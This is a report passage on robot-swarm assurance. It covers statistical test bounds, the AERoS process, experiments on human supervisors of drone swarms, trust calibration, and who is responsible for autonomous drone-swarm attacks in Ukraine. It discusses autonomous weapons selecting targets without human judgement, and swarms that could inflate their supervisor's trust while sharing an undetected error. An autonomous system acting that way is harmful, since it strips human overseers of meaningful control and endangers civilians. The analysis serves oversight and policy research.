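Bounding a Kilobot swarm's error rate at 1% would take 299 runs with no wrong choices, or about 19 days of nonstop testing at 90 minutes per run. A single wrong choice would raise the number of runs needed to 473. Pacheco and colleagues came closer than most, with 200 physical trials in which their swarm never accepted a false landmark. This bounds the rate of such errors at about 1.5%, but only for the mix of attacks they tried.

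Simulated runs are cheap, and 1,000 without a failure would lower the bound on the failure rate to 0.3%. That bound would apply only to the simulated swarm, so engineers would still need real trials to find out how much the real swarm differs from it.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the missions. If engineers run 299 error-free trials in streets with no misleading heat source, they learn almost nothing about how the swarm will perform on a block with a running pump in a basement. To show an error rate below 1% in each of four kinds of street, they would need about 1,200 error-free runs.

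### Turning the evidence into a safety argument

A regulator who receives a proof, a simulation report and some videos still has to work out whether together they show that the swarm is safe. AERoS, the assurance process proposed by Abeywickrama and Wilson, organises this work into six stages:

1. Engineers describe the swarm, its surroundings and its hazards.
2. They turn the hazards into measurable requirements for the whole swarm, including how it must behave when robots fail.
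3. They decide what data and test conditions they need to check those requirements.
4. They design the robots' behaviour and test whether it produces the intended group behaviour.
5. They verify the result, choosing a method to suit each requirement. A faulty wheel is easier to test physically or in simulation, while a model checker suits a limit on stationary robots.
6. They test the complete system in realistic settings where they can shut down the whole swarm.

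At each stage, the engineers also fill in a diagram that links a safety claim to its evidence. The six diagrams make up the safety case. In the last stage, they log how they expect everyday use to differ from the tests, so a reviewer can see which differences they considered.

Hunt and Hauert's checklist helps developers decide whether a swarm is ready to deploy. It includes, for example, whether users could prevent unwanted behaviour. AERoS describes how to gather evidence on such questions, but developers could complete all the AERoS diagrams with evidence from only ten test runs.

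AERoS has had only limited testing. Abeywickrama and Wilson had one safety engineer review the cloakroom requirements and checked most of them in a simulated copy of their laboratory, but they gave no worked example of the whole process. The later cloakroom experiment provides part of that example. The swarm failed its fire-exit requirement, and the team proposed putting a radio beacon at the exit and redesigning the robots to avoid it.

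Abeywickrama and Wilson note that trustworthiness depends on more than safety, and they plan to add requirements for ethics and regulation. In 2023 they reported that the international standards they reviewed covered the safety of individual robots but not hazards that emerge from a group. *Towards applied swarm robotics* found in 2025 that operators of drone swarms typically needed waivers, and that waiver rules differed between countries. Legal certification is a separate step, but it would be easier for regulators if engineers agreed on what a swarm's safety case should contain.

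### How engineers set the limits of an envelope

This process can directly produce an operating envelope. In AERoS, the cloakroom swarm has to work on dry, smooth floors that slope by no more than 20 degrees and have no steps higher than half a centimetre. The test requirements match these limits, so the engineers must simulate slopes across that range and keep the floor dry. If they had tested slopes only up to 10 degrees, they would have to lower the limit or run more tests.

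A swarm that copes with a slope and a crowded floor separately may fail on a crowded slope, so engineers need to test combinations of conditions as well as the limits of each one.

One cloakroom requirement restricts the swarm to places where people carry devices that tell the robots where they are. It was the one requirement the team did not check in simulation. It would rule the swarm out in the earthquake street, where the people under the rubble carry no such devices. Another cloakroom requirement is that a trained person monitors between five and twenty robots at a time. An envelope can therefore include human supervision, and evidence gathered under supervision does not show that the swarm is safe without it.

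Engineers need both a way to detect that the swarm has crossed a limit and a plan for what happens next. Stopping is not always safe, since robots that stopped in front of a fire exit would block it.

### Learned controllers and conditions nobody tested

Outside the envelope, a proof still holds for its model, but the model may no longer describe the swarm. If smoke halves the radio range, a swarm that the Markov chain treats as well mixed may split into groups that rarely meet. Engineers can recalculate if they foresaw the smoke and know how it changes the chances of contact. Trial results come with no formula to recalculate, so engineers have little basis for extending them to untested conditions.

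Learned controllers make the mathematical methods harder to use, because engineers have to estimate from repeated runs how likely a robot is to change its opinion in each situation. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the runs, and any errors affect the results of a model checker that uses them. If the robots keep learning during the mission, they may also stop being identical, which undermines the proofs that hold for swarms of any size. AERoS does not cover learning by individual robots, and suggests combining its guidance with the machine learning guidance from which it was adapted.

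Learned behaviour may also transfer poorly from simulation to real robots. *Towards applied swarm robotics* finds few convincing experiments with real swarms trained by reinforcement learning, and notes that the method is sensitive to inaccurate models even with one robot. It reports better transfer when software assembles a controller from ready-made behaviours.

The trial count works for any controller because it uses only the outcomes, but it applies only to the version that the engineers tested. If they retrain the network or a supplier updates the language model, they can't assume that the earlier failure-free runs still count. A swarm whose software changes every month might never accumulate 299 runs on one version.

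An operator could test a rescue swarm on missions in streets that human teams search anyway. She would have to record the swarm's choice before anyone corrected it, then compare it with where the teams found survivors. After 59 missions without a wrong choice, she would have reasonable evidence that the swarm chooses correctly at least 95% of the time in similar streets. To claim 99%, she would need about 240 more missions without a wrong choice, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

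## Whether a human supervisor improves the decision

A swarm must complete about 300 missions without an error to support a claim of 99% accuracy, and a person will probably supervise many of them. Advocates of supervision assume that this person improves the swarm's decisions in the time available. In an experiment with 28 operators, supervisors improved the decisions considerably, but a better algorithm helped more than supervision did on the difficult ones.

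### Four steps, each harder with a swarm

A supervisor has to perceive the swarm's state, judge where it is heading, choose whether to act, and act in time. A camera feed and a dot on a map show her most of what she needs to perceive about a single robot. For a swarm of fifty, she needs a count of the robots supporting each block. A map of their positions is little help, because supporters of both blocks mix while they advertise.

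It is also harder to predict what a swarm will do next than what a single robot will do. A robot driving east will probably keep driving east, but the same split of opinions in a swarm can lead to opposite outcomes, depending on the robots' decision rule. If 27 of 50 robots advertise a block that is 90% as good as the other, the swarm will tend to drift back to the better block under the voter rule, but move further towards the worse one under the majority rule with two neighbours. An operator who doesn't know which rule the robots use can't tell whether a shift towards the worse block is a passing fluctuation or the start of a mistake.

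If the supervisor decides to intervene, she also has to choose how forcefully. She can switch a few robots to her preferred option, forbid one option or overrule the whole swarm. The side effects depend on how far the robots have progressed towards a decision.

The supervisor's command usually reaches only some of the robots directly, and they then have to pass it on to the rest. Suppose her information about the swarm is ten seconds old, she needs thirty seconds to understand it and decide, the command takes ten seconds to arrive, and the robots take forty to pass it on. The total delay is ninety seconds, so she can't stop a swarm that enters a building one minute after choosing it.

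### Twenty-eight operators, each with four swarms

Cody and colleagues tested whether people could manage all four steps. Each operator supervised four simulated swarms of 200 drones at once. A swarm could search up to 500 metres from its hub, and the four sites in that area were 150, 250 or 350 metres from the hub. The sites' qualities ranged from 0.7 to 1.0, and each drone estimated them with a 10% error. The swarm had to choose the best site, move its hub there and start again. A decision was easy if the best site was the nearest and difficult if it was the farthest.

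The researchers compared three algorithms. The original is biased towards nearby sites. The bias-reducing algorithm makes drones that support nearby sites wait before fully joining the deliberation. It also makes drones recruit in proportion to the distance of the site they support, so each supporter of a site at 350 metres makes about 2.3 times as many recruitment attempts as a supporter of one at 150 metres. In the third, the drones explore and report but never recruit one another, and the operator makes the decisions.

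The operators came from Vanderbilt University and the surrounding area, and most were between 18 and 30. They had a five-minute introduction and practised for five minutes with each algorithm before a twenty-minute trial with twelve decisions. They could send three kinds of request, which reached only the drones in the hub:

- "Investigate" made ten uncommitted drones support a chosen site.
- "Abandon" made the swarm ignore a site.
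- "Decide" committed two drones to a site, and they then recruited the rest. It worked only if at least 30% of the swarm already supported that site.

The researchers also ran the first two algorithms without an operator, simulating each of the 28 trials ten times.

| | Correct, easy decisions | Correct, difficult decisions | Average time, difficult decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm alone | 70% | 7% | 3.2 min |
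| Bias-reducing algorithm alone | 77% | 64% | 5.8 min |
| Original algorithm with operator | 95% | 56% | 4.2 min |
| Bias-reducing algorithm with operator | 94% | 81% | 4.7 min |
| Operator decides | 96% | 88% | 6.2 min |

The published version of the study, *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021), reports that the bias-reducing algorithm was 57% more accurate than the original on difficult decisions without a human supervisor, and 25% more accurate with one. Both figures are differences in percentage points. Without a supervisor, it was right more than nine times as often as the original.

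### What the operator added and what the algorithm added

On difficult decisions, the better algorithm alone raised accuracy by 57 points and an operator alone raised it by 49. Together they raised it by only 75 points, because they corrected some of the same mistakes. The operator added 17 points to the gain from the better algorithm alone, while the algorithm added 25 to the gain from the operator alone.

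The operators corrected 53% of the original algorithm's errors on difficult decisions and 48% of the bias-reducing algorithm's, assuming they never changed a correct decision to a wrong one. They were therefore about equally good at correcting errors with either algorithm, but the bias-reducing algorithm made far fewer errors. These are net figures, because the published averages don't show how often the operators changed correct decisions to wrong ones.

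Supervision did not always slow the swarm down. On difficult decisions, the original algorithm tended to rush to a nearby site, and operators slowed it by about a minute, but they made the bias-reducing algorithm about a minute faster. On easy decisions, they sped up the bias-reducing algorithm and made no significant difference to the original. This experiment does not support the autonomy view's claim that a human check causes too much delay, although its difficult decisions took minutes and a swarm under attack might have only seconds.

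Accuracy was highest when the swarm did not deliberate at all. This is weak evidence that people should make the decision themselves, because the seven-point lead over the supervised bias-reducing algorithm was not statistically significant, and the operators always did this trial last, after forty minutes of practice on the other two. They also sent twice as many requests and took longer.

The operators' advantage came from their screen, which showed every site the swarm had found and marked better ones in a brighter green. They could compare four sites at once, whereas each drone knew about only one, but they had no information from outside the swarm. A program on the operator's tablet could presumably pick the brightest site just as well, though the swarm would then depend on the tablet. The experiment is good evidence that someone who sees all the robots' reports can correct a bias in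 how the robots combine them. It did not test the supervisor's more distinctive contribution, which is knowing something the robots don't. For example, if a pump had made an empty site look promising, the screen would have shown that site in bright green too.

The benefit also depends on how good the swarm already is. Let p be the swarm's accuracy, c the chance that the operator corrects a wrong decision and s the chance that she spoils a right one. Accuracy with supervision is then

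p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c,

which is higher than p only if (1 − p)c is greater than ps. Suppose she corrects half of the swarm's errors. If the swarm is right 64% of the time, she improves the result as long as she spoils fewer than 28% of its correct decisions. If it is right 95% of the time, she has to spoil fewer than 2.6%. An operator who helps an early version of a swarm could therefore harm a later one without becoming any worse at her job.

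### Supervising a swarm that decides without waiting

Cody and colleagues say that teams using the bias-reducing algorithm needed less operator influence, which is true of interventions but not of requests. Interventions, which they define as telling a swarm to abandon a site that at least 10% of its drones already supported, fell from 4.8 to 2.2 per operator over twelve decisions. Operators sent requests slightly more often with the bias-reducing algorithm, at 0.66 per minute for each decision compared with 0.57.

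The algorithms differed more clearly in how much those requests mattered. With the original algorithm, difficult decisions were more often correct when the operator sent more requests (r = 0.58), but the researchers found no such relationship with the bias-reducing algorithm. Operators who scored higher on a test of mentally rotating shapes also did somewhat better with the original algorithm, but not with the other. A swarm with a better decision algorithm therefore depends less on the operator having time and aptitude for the work.

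About once a minute, the researchers asked a question to test the operator's awareness of the situation. The questions covered what the swarms were doing, what it meant, and what would happen next, such as which swarm would decide first. Operators correctly answered 79% of the questions about the future with the original algorithm and 90% with the bias-reducing one, which was slower and may have given them more time to see what was coming. When operators ran everything themselves, they knew the present state best but answered only 77% of the questions about the future correctly, perhaps because issuing commands kept them busy.

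Operators also completed NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, and reported more mental demand and time pressure when they shared decisions with a swarm than when they decided alone. Cody and colleagues suggest that an operator who shares decisions has to follow and anticipate the swarm's deliberation, because the swarm will reach a decision even if she doesn't intervene. Practice may explain part of the difference, because the trial in which operators decided alone came last. If the finding holds, having a veto could be more tiring than having full control, even though it leaves the person less to do.

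### Why a command can come too early

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* to describe an operator's need to let a swarm's algorithms stabilise before issuing new commands. They found evidence of the effect when people guided a swarm that foraged for targets. Operators exploited it in different ways, which led to two equally successful strategies.

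A command sent too early can do harm because changes take time to spread through a swarm. Suppose an operator orders a moving group to turn north, and only the ten nearest robots receive the order. They turn, and the change spreads outwards as each robot adjusts to its neighbours. If she orders a turn to the west while half the group is still turning north, some robots will steer between the two directions, and those at the edge may lose contact. If she waits until the whole group has turned north, it will be together when it receives the second order.

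Waiting can help even if the swarm stays together and receives every command at once. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* that the effect exists in a class of systems that follow linear equations. For example, an operator has sent a swarm along a street to a point 100 metres away but now wants it at 60 metres. The swarm slows down as it approaches its target, covering 63% of the remaining distance each minute.

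- If she changes the order immediately, the swarm takes about 4.1 minutes to get within a metre of the new point, because it slows down on the way.
- If she leaves the old order in place for 55 seconds, the swarm has just reached 60 metres, and the new order only has to keep it there.
- If she waits two minutes, the swarm has overshot to 86 metres and takes about 5.3 minutes in total.

The operator therefore has to wait the right length of time, which is hard to judge by eye. Nagavalli and colleagues developed an algorithm that calculates the best moment to give a command, and suggest that automated aids could use it to advise operators. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants learned to come close to the best timing when giving commands to a swarm that was changing shape. They did better with displays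 that showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on.

These experiments and proofs concern swarms that forage or form shapes. Nobody in them had to judge whether a swarm was choosing the right building, but the update rules suggest that timing would matter there too. For example, fifty robots might follow the majority rule with two neighbours and be evenly split between two blocks, the worse of which is 90% as good as the better one. An operator who switches two robots to the worse block then pushes the swarm past its tipping point. Once forty-five robots favour the better block, the same push makes almost no difference, so the operator has most influence when the swarm has gathered the least evidence.

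If a supervisor with a veto steps in early, she may disrupt a deliberation that would have ended well, but if she waits for the swarm to settle, she may have only seconds left to intervene. Designers could ease this conflict with a command that holds the robots at the entrance without changing their opinions. The swarm could then finish deliberating, and she could examine a stable choice.

### How much influence is enough

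Other experiments suggest that the right amount of intervention depends on the environment. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) reviews several. In one, swarms foraged best without human influence in simple environments, but in complex environments they did best when an operator could select and direct a group of robots. In another, swarms needed an operator's help to get through small passages and around many obstacles, but operators who intervened too much prevented the automatic search from working.

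In one of the reviewed experiments, a swarm chose the best of several sites, and operators could place beacons to attract support to a location. Light influence gave high performance when the information about the sites was reliable, and heavy influence worked best when the information was inaccurate or incomplete. This fits the envelope view better than a rule that a human should always approve the decision or always stay out of it. However, choosing the right level of influence requires the operator to know how good the information is, and a swarm misled by a shared sensor flaw shows no sign of the error.

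### What the operator's screen should show

An operator rarely sees the swarm, so her judgement depends heavily on the display. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, compared two displays in a version of the task with four swarms of 200 drones. One showed every drone. The other showed each swarm as a single symbol, shaded to indicate how many drones were undecided, in favour of a site, committed or on the move. Teams performed better with the symbols, and differences in the operators' abilities had less effect on the results.

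Hiding the individual robots doesn't always help. In an experiment cited in the same article, operators had to steer a swarm toward or away from a place, and they did worse with abstract displays than with displays showing every robot. This makes sense, because steering depends on where the robots are, whereas supervising a choice depends on how many support each option. The operator in the earthquake street would need a display of the support for each option while the robots deliberate, and perhaps one showing every robot once they start moving.

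A display can also compensate for a slow connection. In the foraging experiment by Walker and colleagues, delay made it harder for operators to find targets. According to Roundtree and colleagues, operators with the delay did as well as those without it when a display predicted where each robot would be twenty seconds later. The prediction has to come from a model of the swarm, though, so it could mislead operators most when the robots behave in ways the engineers did not expect.

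A good algorithm and a good display do not necessarily make a good system. Roundtree and colleagues later tested the bias-reducing algorithm and the operator-run one with both displays to find which combination was easiest to understand and use. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, they report that no single combination was best.

With some displays, people score almost perfectly on the narrower task of noticing signals about a swarm's status. In a simulated convoy mission, people who monitored a swarm while planning for another robot detected and recognised 99.9% of these signals, which reached them through sight, sound and vibration. Noticing an alarm is easier than judging a decision without one. An operator with this display would reliably notice that her swarm had split into two groups, but she could still miss that a united swarm had picked the wrong block.

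### Trust that follows appearances

Even with a good display, operators may misjudge how far to rely on the swarm. In *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, Pang and Liu (2020) showed 50 online participants videos of six simulated drones, one of which had a damaged motor that slowed it and pushed it off course. In the two tasks, 51% and 41% of participants spotted the part of the group where the problem was, but only 11% and 17% identified the faulty drone from its own movements. Participants still rated the faulty drone fairly easy to identify, at 3.8 and 4.0 on a scale of 1 to 5.

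Pang and Liu then had the drones give less weight to information from untrustworthy neighbours. The group flew straighter, participants reported fewer faults, and average trust rose from about 2 to about 4 out of 5. The higher rating was a reasonable judgement of how the group was flying, but the damaged drone was still in the group, and an operator who saw only the corrected flight might not realise that she had one fewer working drone than she thought.

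More recent work suggests that people also judge swarms by qualities that have little to do with results. In the first study in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, 90 online observers watched simulated teams of ten robots search for a target. The observers knew that all the robots were meant to reach it as quickly as possible. The researchers varied the robots' speed, their spacing and how long they shared the target's location, and completion times ranged from 13 to 103 seconds as a result.

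Observers preferred robot teams that seemed competent or warm. On a common scale, perceived competence had a weight of 0.92 in their preferences and perceived warmth 0.74, compared with 0.12 for how quickly the team finished. Robots that kept further apart seemed more competent, and robots that shared information for longer seemed warmer. In the second study, 16 people each steered one robot in a team, and their ratings followed the same general pattern. The studies measured preference, not trust or reliance, so they do not show that people would follow a likeable swarm when it is wrong. Still, they give buyers good reason to look at test results before watching a demonstration.

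Trust also changes at different rates in different people. Following *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (2020) by Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, Williams and colleagues describe trust in terms of a supervisor's willingness to delegate. Their 51 participants, who set the radius of a ring of searching robots, reported each rise or fall in their trust during the search. The researchers then fitted a simple model to each person's reports:

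new trust = A × old trust + B × recent performance + a constant.

The model uses one pair of values for A and B when the robots do well and another when they do badly, so it can represent people who lose trust faster than they regain it. About 33% of participants were in this "pessimistic" group. Another 8%, or about four people, gained trust quickly and lost it slowly. The remaining 59%, whom the researchers call ambivalent, were in between.

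Predictions based on these groups had a smaller maximum error than predictions from one model for everybody, which supports the idea that a display designed for an average operator will be wrong for many real ones. The details of the fitted models are less certain. In the model for the pessimistic group, B is negative whether the robots are performing well or badly, which implies that better recent performance lowers trust. Some of these people were probably reacting to something other than the rate at which the robots found survivors.

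Williams and colleagues hope that a swarm will eventually estimate its supervisor's trust and guide it towards an appropriate level. This would help calibrate the supervisor's trust only if the swarm could accurately estimate its own reliability. If all the robots shared an undetected error, the swarm could encourage the supervisor to trust it, even though the supervisor is the only person in a position to notice the error.

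None of these trust studies measured overreliance directly, because that requires comparing what people let a swarm do with how often it was right. The experiment by Cody and colleagues comes closer. On difficult decisions, the original algorithm was almost always wrong by itself, and its supervisors still let 44% of those decisions end badly. Lack of time may explain many of these failures, since each operator had four swarms to watch. But the operators also rated the original algorithm's ability to choose sites at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for an algorithm that was right far more often, so their trust had what Lee and See call poor resolution.

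### Whether better interfaces and training would help

Defenders of supervision can reply that disappointing results reflect poor interfaces and training as short as five minutes. The experiments partly support this, and designers can fix the interface problems. Operators learned to time their commands, a predictive display made up for a slow connection, and a simpler display helped people with different abilities. Cody and colleagues suspect that operators sometimes repeated requests because the screen did not make clear what the earlier ones had done.

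Better graphics won't reveal an error that every robot shares, because a display can only show information that reaches it. Training doesn't give operators more time if the robots act faster than anyone can understand them. Money spent on interfaces could also be spent on the swarm itself. In the four-swarm experiment, replacing the algorithm gained 25 points on difficult decisions and halved the number of interventions, with the same operators and screen.

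Supervisors may also perform better in the laboratory than in the field. The operators in that experiment had twelve decisions to follow in twenty minutes, so they always had something to do, and the screen showed the quality of every site the drones had found. A rescue supervisor might watch a reliable swarm for hours before it makes a mistake, and her attention may have wandered by then.

If researchers blame the interface for every failure, no result could show that supervision itself doesn't help. A fair test would hold the display, training and time allowed constant, and compare supervised and unsupervised swarms on the same missions. In some missions, the operator should have information that the robots lack, such as a neighbour's report that a block is empty, and in others she should see only what the robots report. If trained operators improved the decision only when they had outside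 information, a team could reserve human checks for missions where such information is likely to exist.

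## Who answers for a decision no single robot made

Even a supervisor who does little to improve a swarm's decisions may be worth having, because somebody should answer for the result. Suppose all fifty robots enter the western block and a man dies under the eastern one. His family asks who chose the western block. The operator was watching three other streets, the engineers were at home, and no robot's log contains the decision.

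### The argument for a responsibility gap

Philosophers first discussed this problem for single machines. Andreas Matthias named it in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which concerns machines that keep learning in use, so that even their makers can't predict them. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Combined, their arguments run as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for harm only if they could control or foresee what caused it.
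2. The makers and users of an autonomous machine can neither control nor foresee what it will choose.
3. So it is unfair to hold them responsible for its choices.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible either, because punishing it makes no sense.
5. So there are harms for which nobody is responsible.
6. In war, it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
7. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons.

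Matthias stops at step 5 and leaves society to choose between giving up such machines and accepting the responsibility gap. Steps 6 and 7 come from Sparrow.

Step 2 is the weakest, because people can foresee a risk without foreseeing the event. Suppose tests show that a swarm picks the wrong target on 2% of its missions. A commander who sends it on fifty missions can't tell which will go wrong, but he should expect about one failure, and the chance of at least one is 64%. A doctor who prescribes a drug with a rare side effect is in much the same position, and people still hold the doctor responsible for prescribing it.

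This supports the usual reply to the argument, that whoever chose to deploy the system remains responsible. Michael Carey makes this reply in his article for the Lieber Institute. He argues that a commander who uses an autonomous system is using a weapon, and that the duties to spare civilians and take precautions stay with the commander and the state.

Sparrow accepted that commanders already answer for weapons that miss, but thought that the more freedom a weapon has to choose its target, the less fair it is to blame them for its choice. I think he is right about only some cases. A commander who skipped the tests or ignored the results is to blame. If he took every reasonable precaution and the swarm still killed the wrong people, blaming him would be unfair, and there is a gap in responsibility. The state could still owe compensation, and the commander could owe an explanation, as after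 the crash of a well-maintained aircraft. That may not be enough for deliberate killing, but people already accept something like it from surgeons and firefighters, so it is probably enough for a rescue swarm.

The gap is wider in criminal law, because a conviction for a war crime usually requires intent or knowledge. So a commander who was merely careless may deserve blame but not be convicted.

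### What a swarm adds to the argument

When a swarm of fifty robots makes a decision, the people around them are just as responsible for it as they would be if a single robot had made it. Responsibility can thin out in a human committee, where each of ten members can point to the other nine. This doesn't happen in a swarm, because robots have no responsibility to divide among themselves.

A swarm makes causes harder to find. Suppose twelve armed drones attack when at least seven classify a truck as military. Nine do, but the truck is civilian. The attack would have gone ahead even if one of those nine had classified the truck correctly, so an investigator can't name a drone whose error made the difference. She may still find the cause in the image classifier that all twelve share, or in an engineer's decision to require only seven votes.

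A swarm's behavior is also harder to foresee. A commander who had read only single-drone test reports could honestly say that he had not expected what the group did. That is a poor excuse, and the blame then falls on the decision to deploy drones that nobody had tested as a group.

The people involved can also point to one another. Burak Oktenli, also writing for the Lieber Institute, summarises four difficulties that Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI identified in 2022:

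- Lawyers disagree about how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons.
- Unpredictable software makes old disputes about fault worse.
- So many people contribute, from programmers to commanders, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.
- The commander may be unable to foresee the system's conduct when he commits to using it.

Oktenli regards only the last of the four as even partly an engineering problem. None of them is unique to swarms, but a swarm makes the last one worse, for the reason just given, and may also make the third worse if its robots come from several makers or owners.

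### Three ways to compose a decision

Oktenli's contribution is to examine the rule that turns the drones' separate readings into one action. Engineers and commanders choose this rule long before the flight, and he argues that their choice determines where anyone can later locate responsibility. He describes three patterns, all of which he sees in the war in Ukraine.

In one model, a small group attacks only when every member's own targeting threshold is met. Oktenli places Ukraine's small drone teams early in the war close to this model. He considers responsibility relatively easy to trace in such teams because the human confirmations are explicit and on record. But that advantage depends on people giving the confirmations. If software checks each threshold, the record will still show a clear chain of confirmations, but no person will have made them.

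In another of Oktenli's patterns, a large operation succeeds when enough drones reach their targets, and the planners accept that many will not. Investigators can't tell from any single drone's conduct whether the operation was lawful, so they need a record of how the whole group behaved. Oktenli thinks Ukraine is moving towards this pattern as software takes over more of the coordination. This pattern is the closest of his to the swarms in this report, but he defines it by how many drones succeed and doesn't discuss drones that change one another's opinions. When drones do influence one another in this way, investigators also need to know which drones influenced which others.

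In the remaining pattern, one drone leads and the others follow. The group has a controller, so it isn't strictly a swarm. In principle, it is easy to say who is responsible, because somebody set the leader's parameters. But every follower repeats the leader's mistakes, so it matters whether that person understood what the followers would do. Russia's V2U attack drones have a related weakness. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article from The Economist, they attack targets in order of priority and recognise their place in the queue by the colour of one another's wings. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and take its followers with it.

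The choice of rule can greatly affect the risk to people on the ground. Suppose each of three drones mistakes a bus for a military truck 10% of the time, independently of the others. If all three must agree, they attack the bus 0.1% of the time. If two are enough, they attack it 2.8% of the time, or 28 times as often. Whoever relaxed the rule accepted that increase and can reasonably be asked to justify it. If the drones always err together because they share a flaw, the rate is 10% under either rule, so the person who chose identical sensors also bears some responsibility.

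Oktenli therefore wants lawyers to examine the composition rule during the weapons review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. Before the swarm flies, the reviewer should be able to identify where a human makes a judgement in each mode of operation. This modest requirement would expose any mode in which no human does so. Some states that use or sell armed drones, including the United States and Turkey, are not parties to the protocol.

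### Why a complete record is not enough

Investigators can do little without a record that nobody can alter afterwards, such as the blockchains some researchers have given robots. Oktenli would make such a record a baseline requirement. A good record shows when the sensors agreed, the probability the system assigned to its conclusion, what led to that conclusion, and whether the conclusion changed before it settled. A legal adviser could use this to judge whether the attackers took proper precautions.

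However, even such a record won't expose an enemy who gradually distorts a swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks, because the entries remain consistent with one another and the probabilities look orderly. Oktenli therefore treats the integrity of the incoming data as a separate obligation. A record also can't supply a human decision that the design never required. If nobody judged whether the truck was military, even a perfect log can only show that the judgment wasn't made.

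There may also be few records to examine. Gerald Mako points out in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that drones flying without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. An attack drone that explodes on its target also destroys any data stored on board. A swarm could reduce this problem by copying each drone's log to its neighbours, as long as some of them survive.

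### Moyes and Carey on nominal control

Moyes, the disarmament campaigner, set out his position with Heather Roff in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not have substantial control. They conclude that the user needs predictable technology, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, and a chance to judge and intervene in time. Oktenli paraphrases Moyes as also requiring that people know where the machine's information came from and how current it was.

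Their second premise counts against some forms of supervision as much as against autonomy. If an operator has a formal veto but too little time to use it, an inquiry may still blame her. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. The family then has someone to blame, but she isn't the person who made the important choices.

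Carey is just as critical of hurried approvals as Moyes, but he expects jamming to remove the chance to intervene that Moyes wants to preserve. He looks instead for a decision that a commander can still make carefully.

He finds two. The commander first selects a program, which specifies the types of target a weapon may attack, the rules it applies and how much it may do alone. Commanders of warships with the Aegis defence system already work this way, choosing among programs for different threats without approving every interception. Carey does not think this is enough for fast-moving swarms. One flight may cross a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy territory, and a commander can't change the program along the way if the communication link is down.

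The commander therefore also divides the map into cells. Each cell has a risk class, a limit on autonomy and a time window. Each weapon has a certified rating for each program. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated weapon may attack a defined class of target on its own until the window closes. In a cell with a hospital, only weapons with a higher rating may choose targets, and the rest need direct human control. The drone carries the map and a clock, so it can change mode without a signal. When a window closes, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode.

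Each boundary then has an author, a time it was set and an expiry date. After a bad strike, investigators can ask whether the commander classified the cell correctly, whether the weapon was honestly certified, and whether the commander should have opened the cell. These are much better questions than who controlled a drone that had lost its link. This also answers step 2 of Sparrow's argument, because the commander could judge the risk when he opened the cell.

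### Testing the map proposal

People move after the commander has drawn the map, so it may be out of date by the time of the attack. Between activation and attack, a soldier may surrender or be wounded, and the law then protects him even though the map still shows an enemy position. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), raised this problem in an AFP interview carried in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*.

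Short windows make it less likely that a civilian will wander into an open cell. Suppose there is a 1% chance per hour that a civilian enters any given cell. If a commander opens twenty cells for six hours, the chance that a civilian enters at least one is 70%. If he opens them for half an hour, it is about 10%. But shorter windows require more decisions, and they do little to protect a soldier who surrenders seconds before the attack.

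More decisions could also bring back the problem that Carey set out to solve. If a staff officer gives a commander 400 cells to review in an hour, each gets nine seconds. Carey replies that commanders, unlike operators approving strikes, can make the cells large enough to leave time for a proper review, but larger cells are more likely to contain something that should not be attacked. He would also welcome maps drafted by AI if people make the final designation, but a commander who signs those maps without checking them is in the same position as an operator who approves strikes without checking them.

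Carey admits that certificates are another weak point. He assigns ratings to individual systems, but a swarm would have to earn its rating as a group, by completing hundreds of missions without a mistake or a change in software.

The proposal also leaves open what happens when a swarm straddles a boundary. Thirty drones may be in an open cell and twenty over the hospital next door. If all fifty choose a target together, the thirty could outvote the twenty and direct an attack that the stricter cell's rules forbid. A commander could apply the strictest cell's rules to the joint decision, but then one straggler over the hospital could hold up the other forty-nine.

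The map works best for objects such as tanks or radars, in places that civilians have left, and for short periods. Gisel similarly considers the risks of warships' automatic missile defence relatively limited on the high seas, where the targets have identifiable signatures. He is more worried about weapons that search for targets on land, and the ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Carey's proposal is much less convincing for such weapons, since whether a person is a lawful target can change faster than any map can be updated.

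### What drone swarms in Ukraine decide

In the systems that news organisations report are in use in Ukraine, the software mostly decides how to carry out an attack and a person chooses the target. The best documented is Pasika, made by Sine Engineering in Lviv. Its drones navigate themselves to a preset area, circle there and communicate by radio until an operator orders them to strike targets the operator has identified. The Straits Times quotes a Ukrainian operator who found it highly effective against massed assaults.

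| System | What the software decides | What the operator decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika | Route to the area | Targets and when to strike | News report with an account from a soldier |
| Swarmer, one scout and two bombers | How the bombers carry out the attack | Finds the target with the scout | News report of a first success in September 2025 |
| Nemyx | Order of attack and replacement of lost drones | Target | US military video; use in Ukraine unconfirmed |
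| Ten drones near Chasiv Yar | Search, choice of target and attack | Whether to switch to this mode | One developer's claim |

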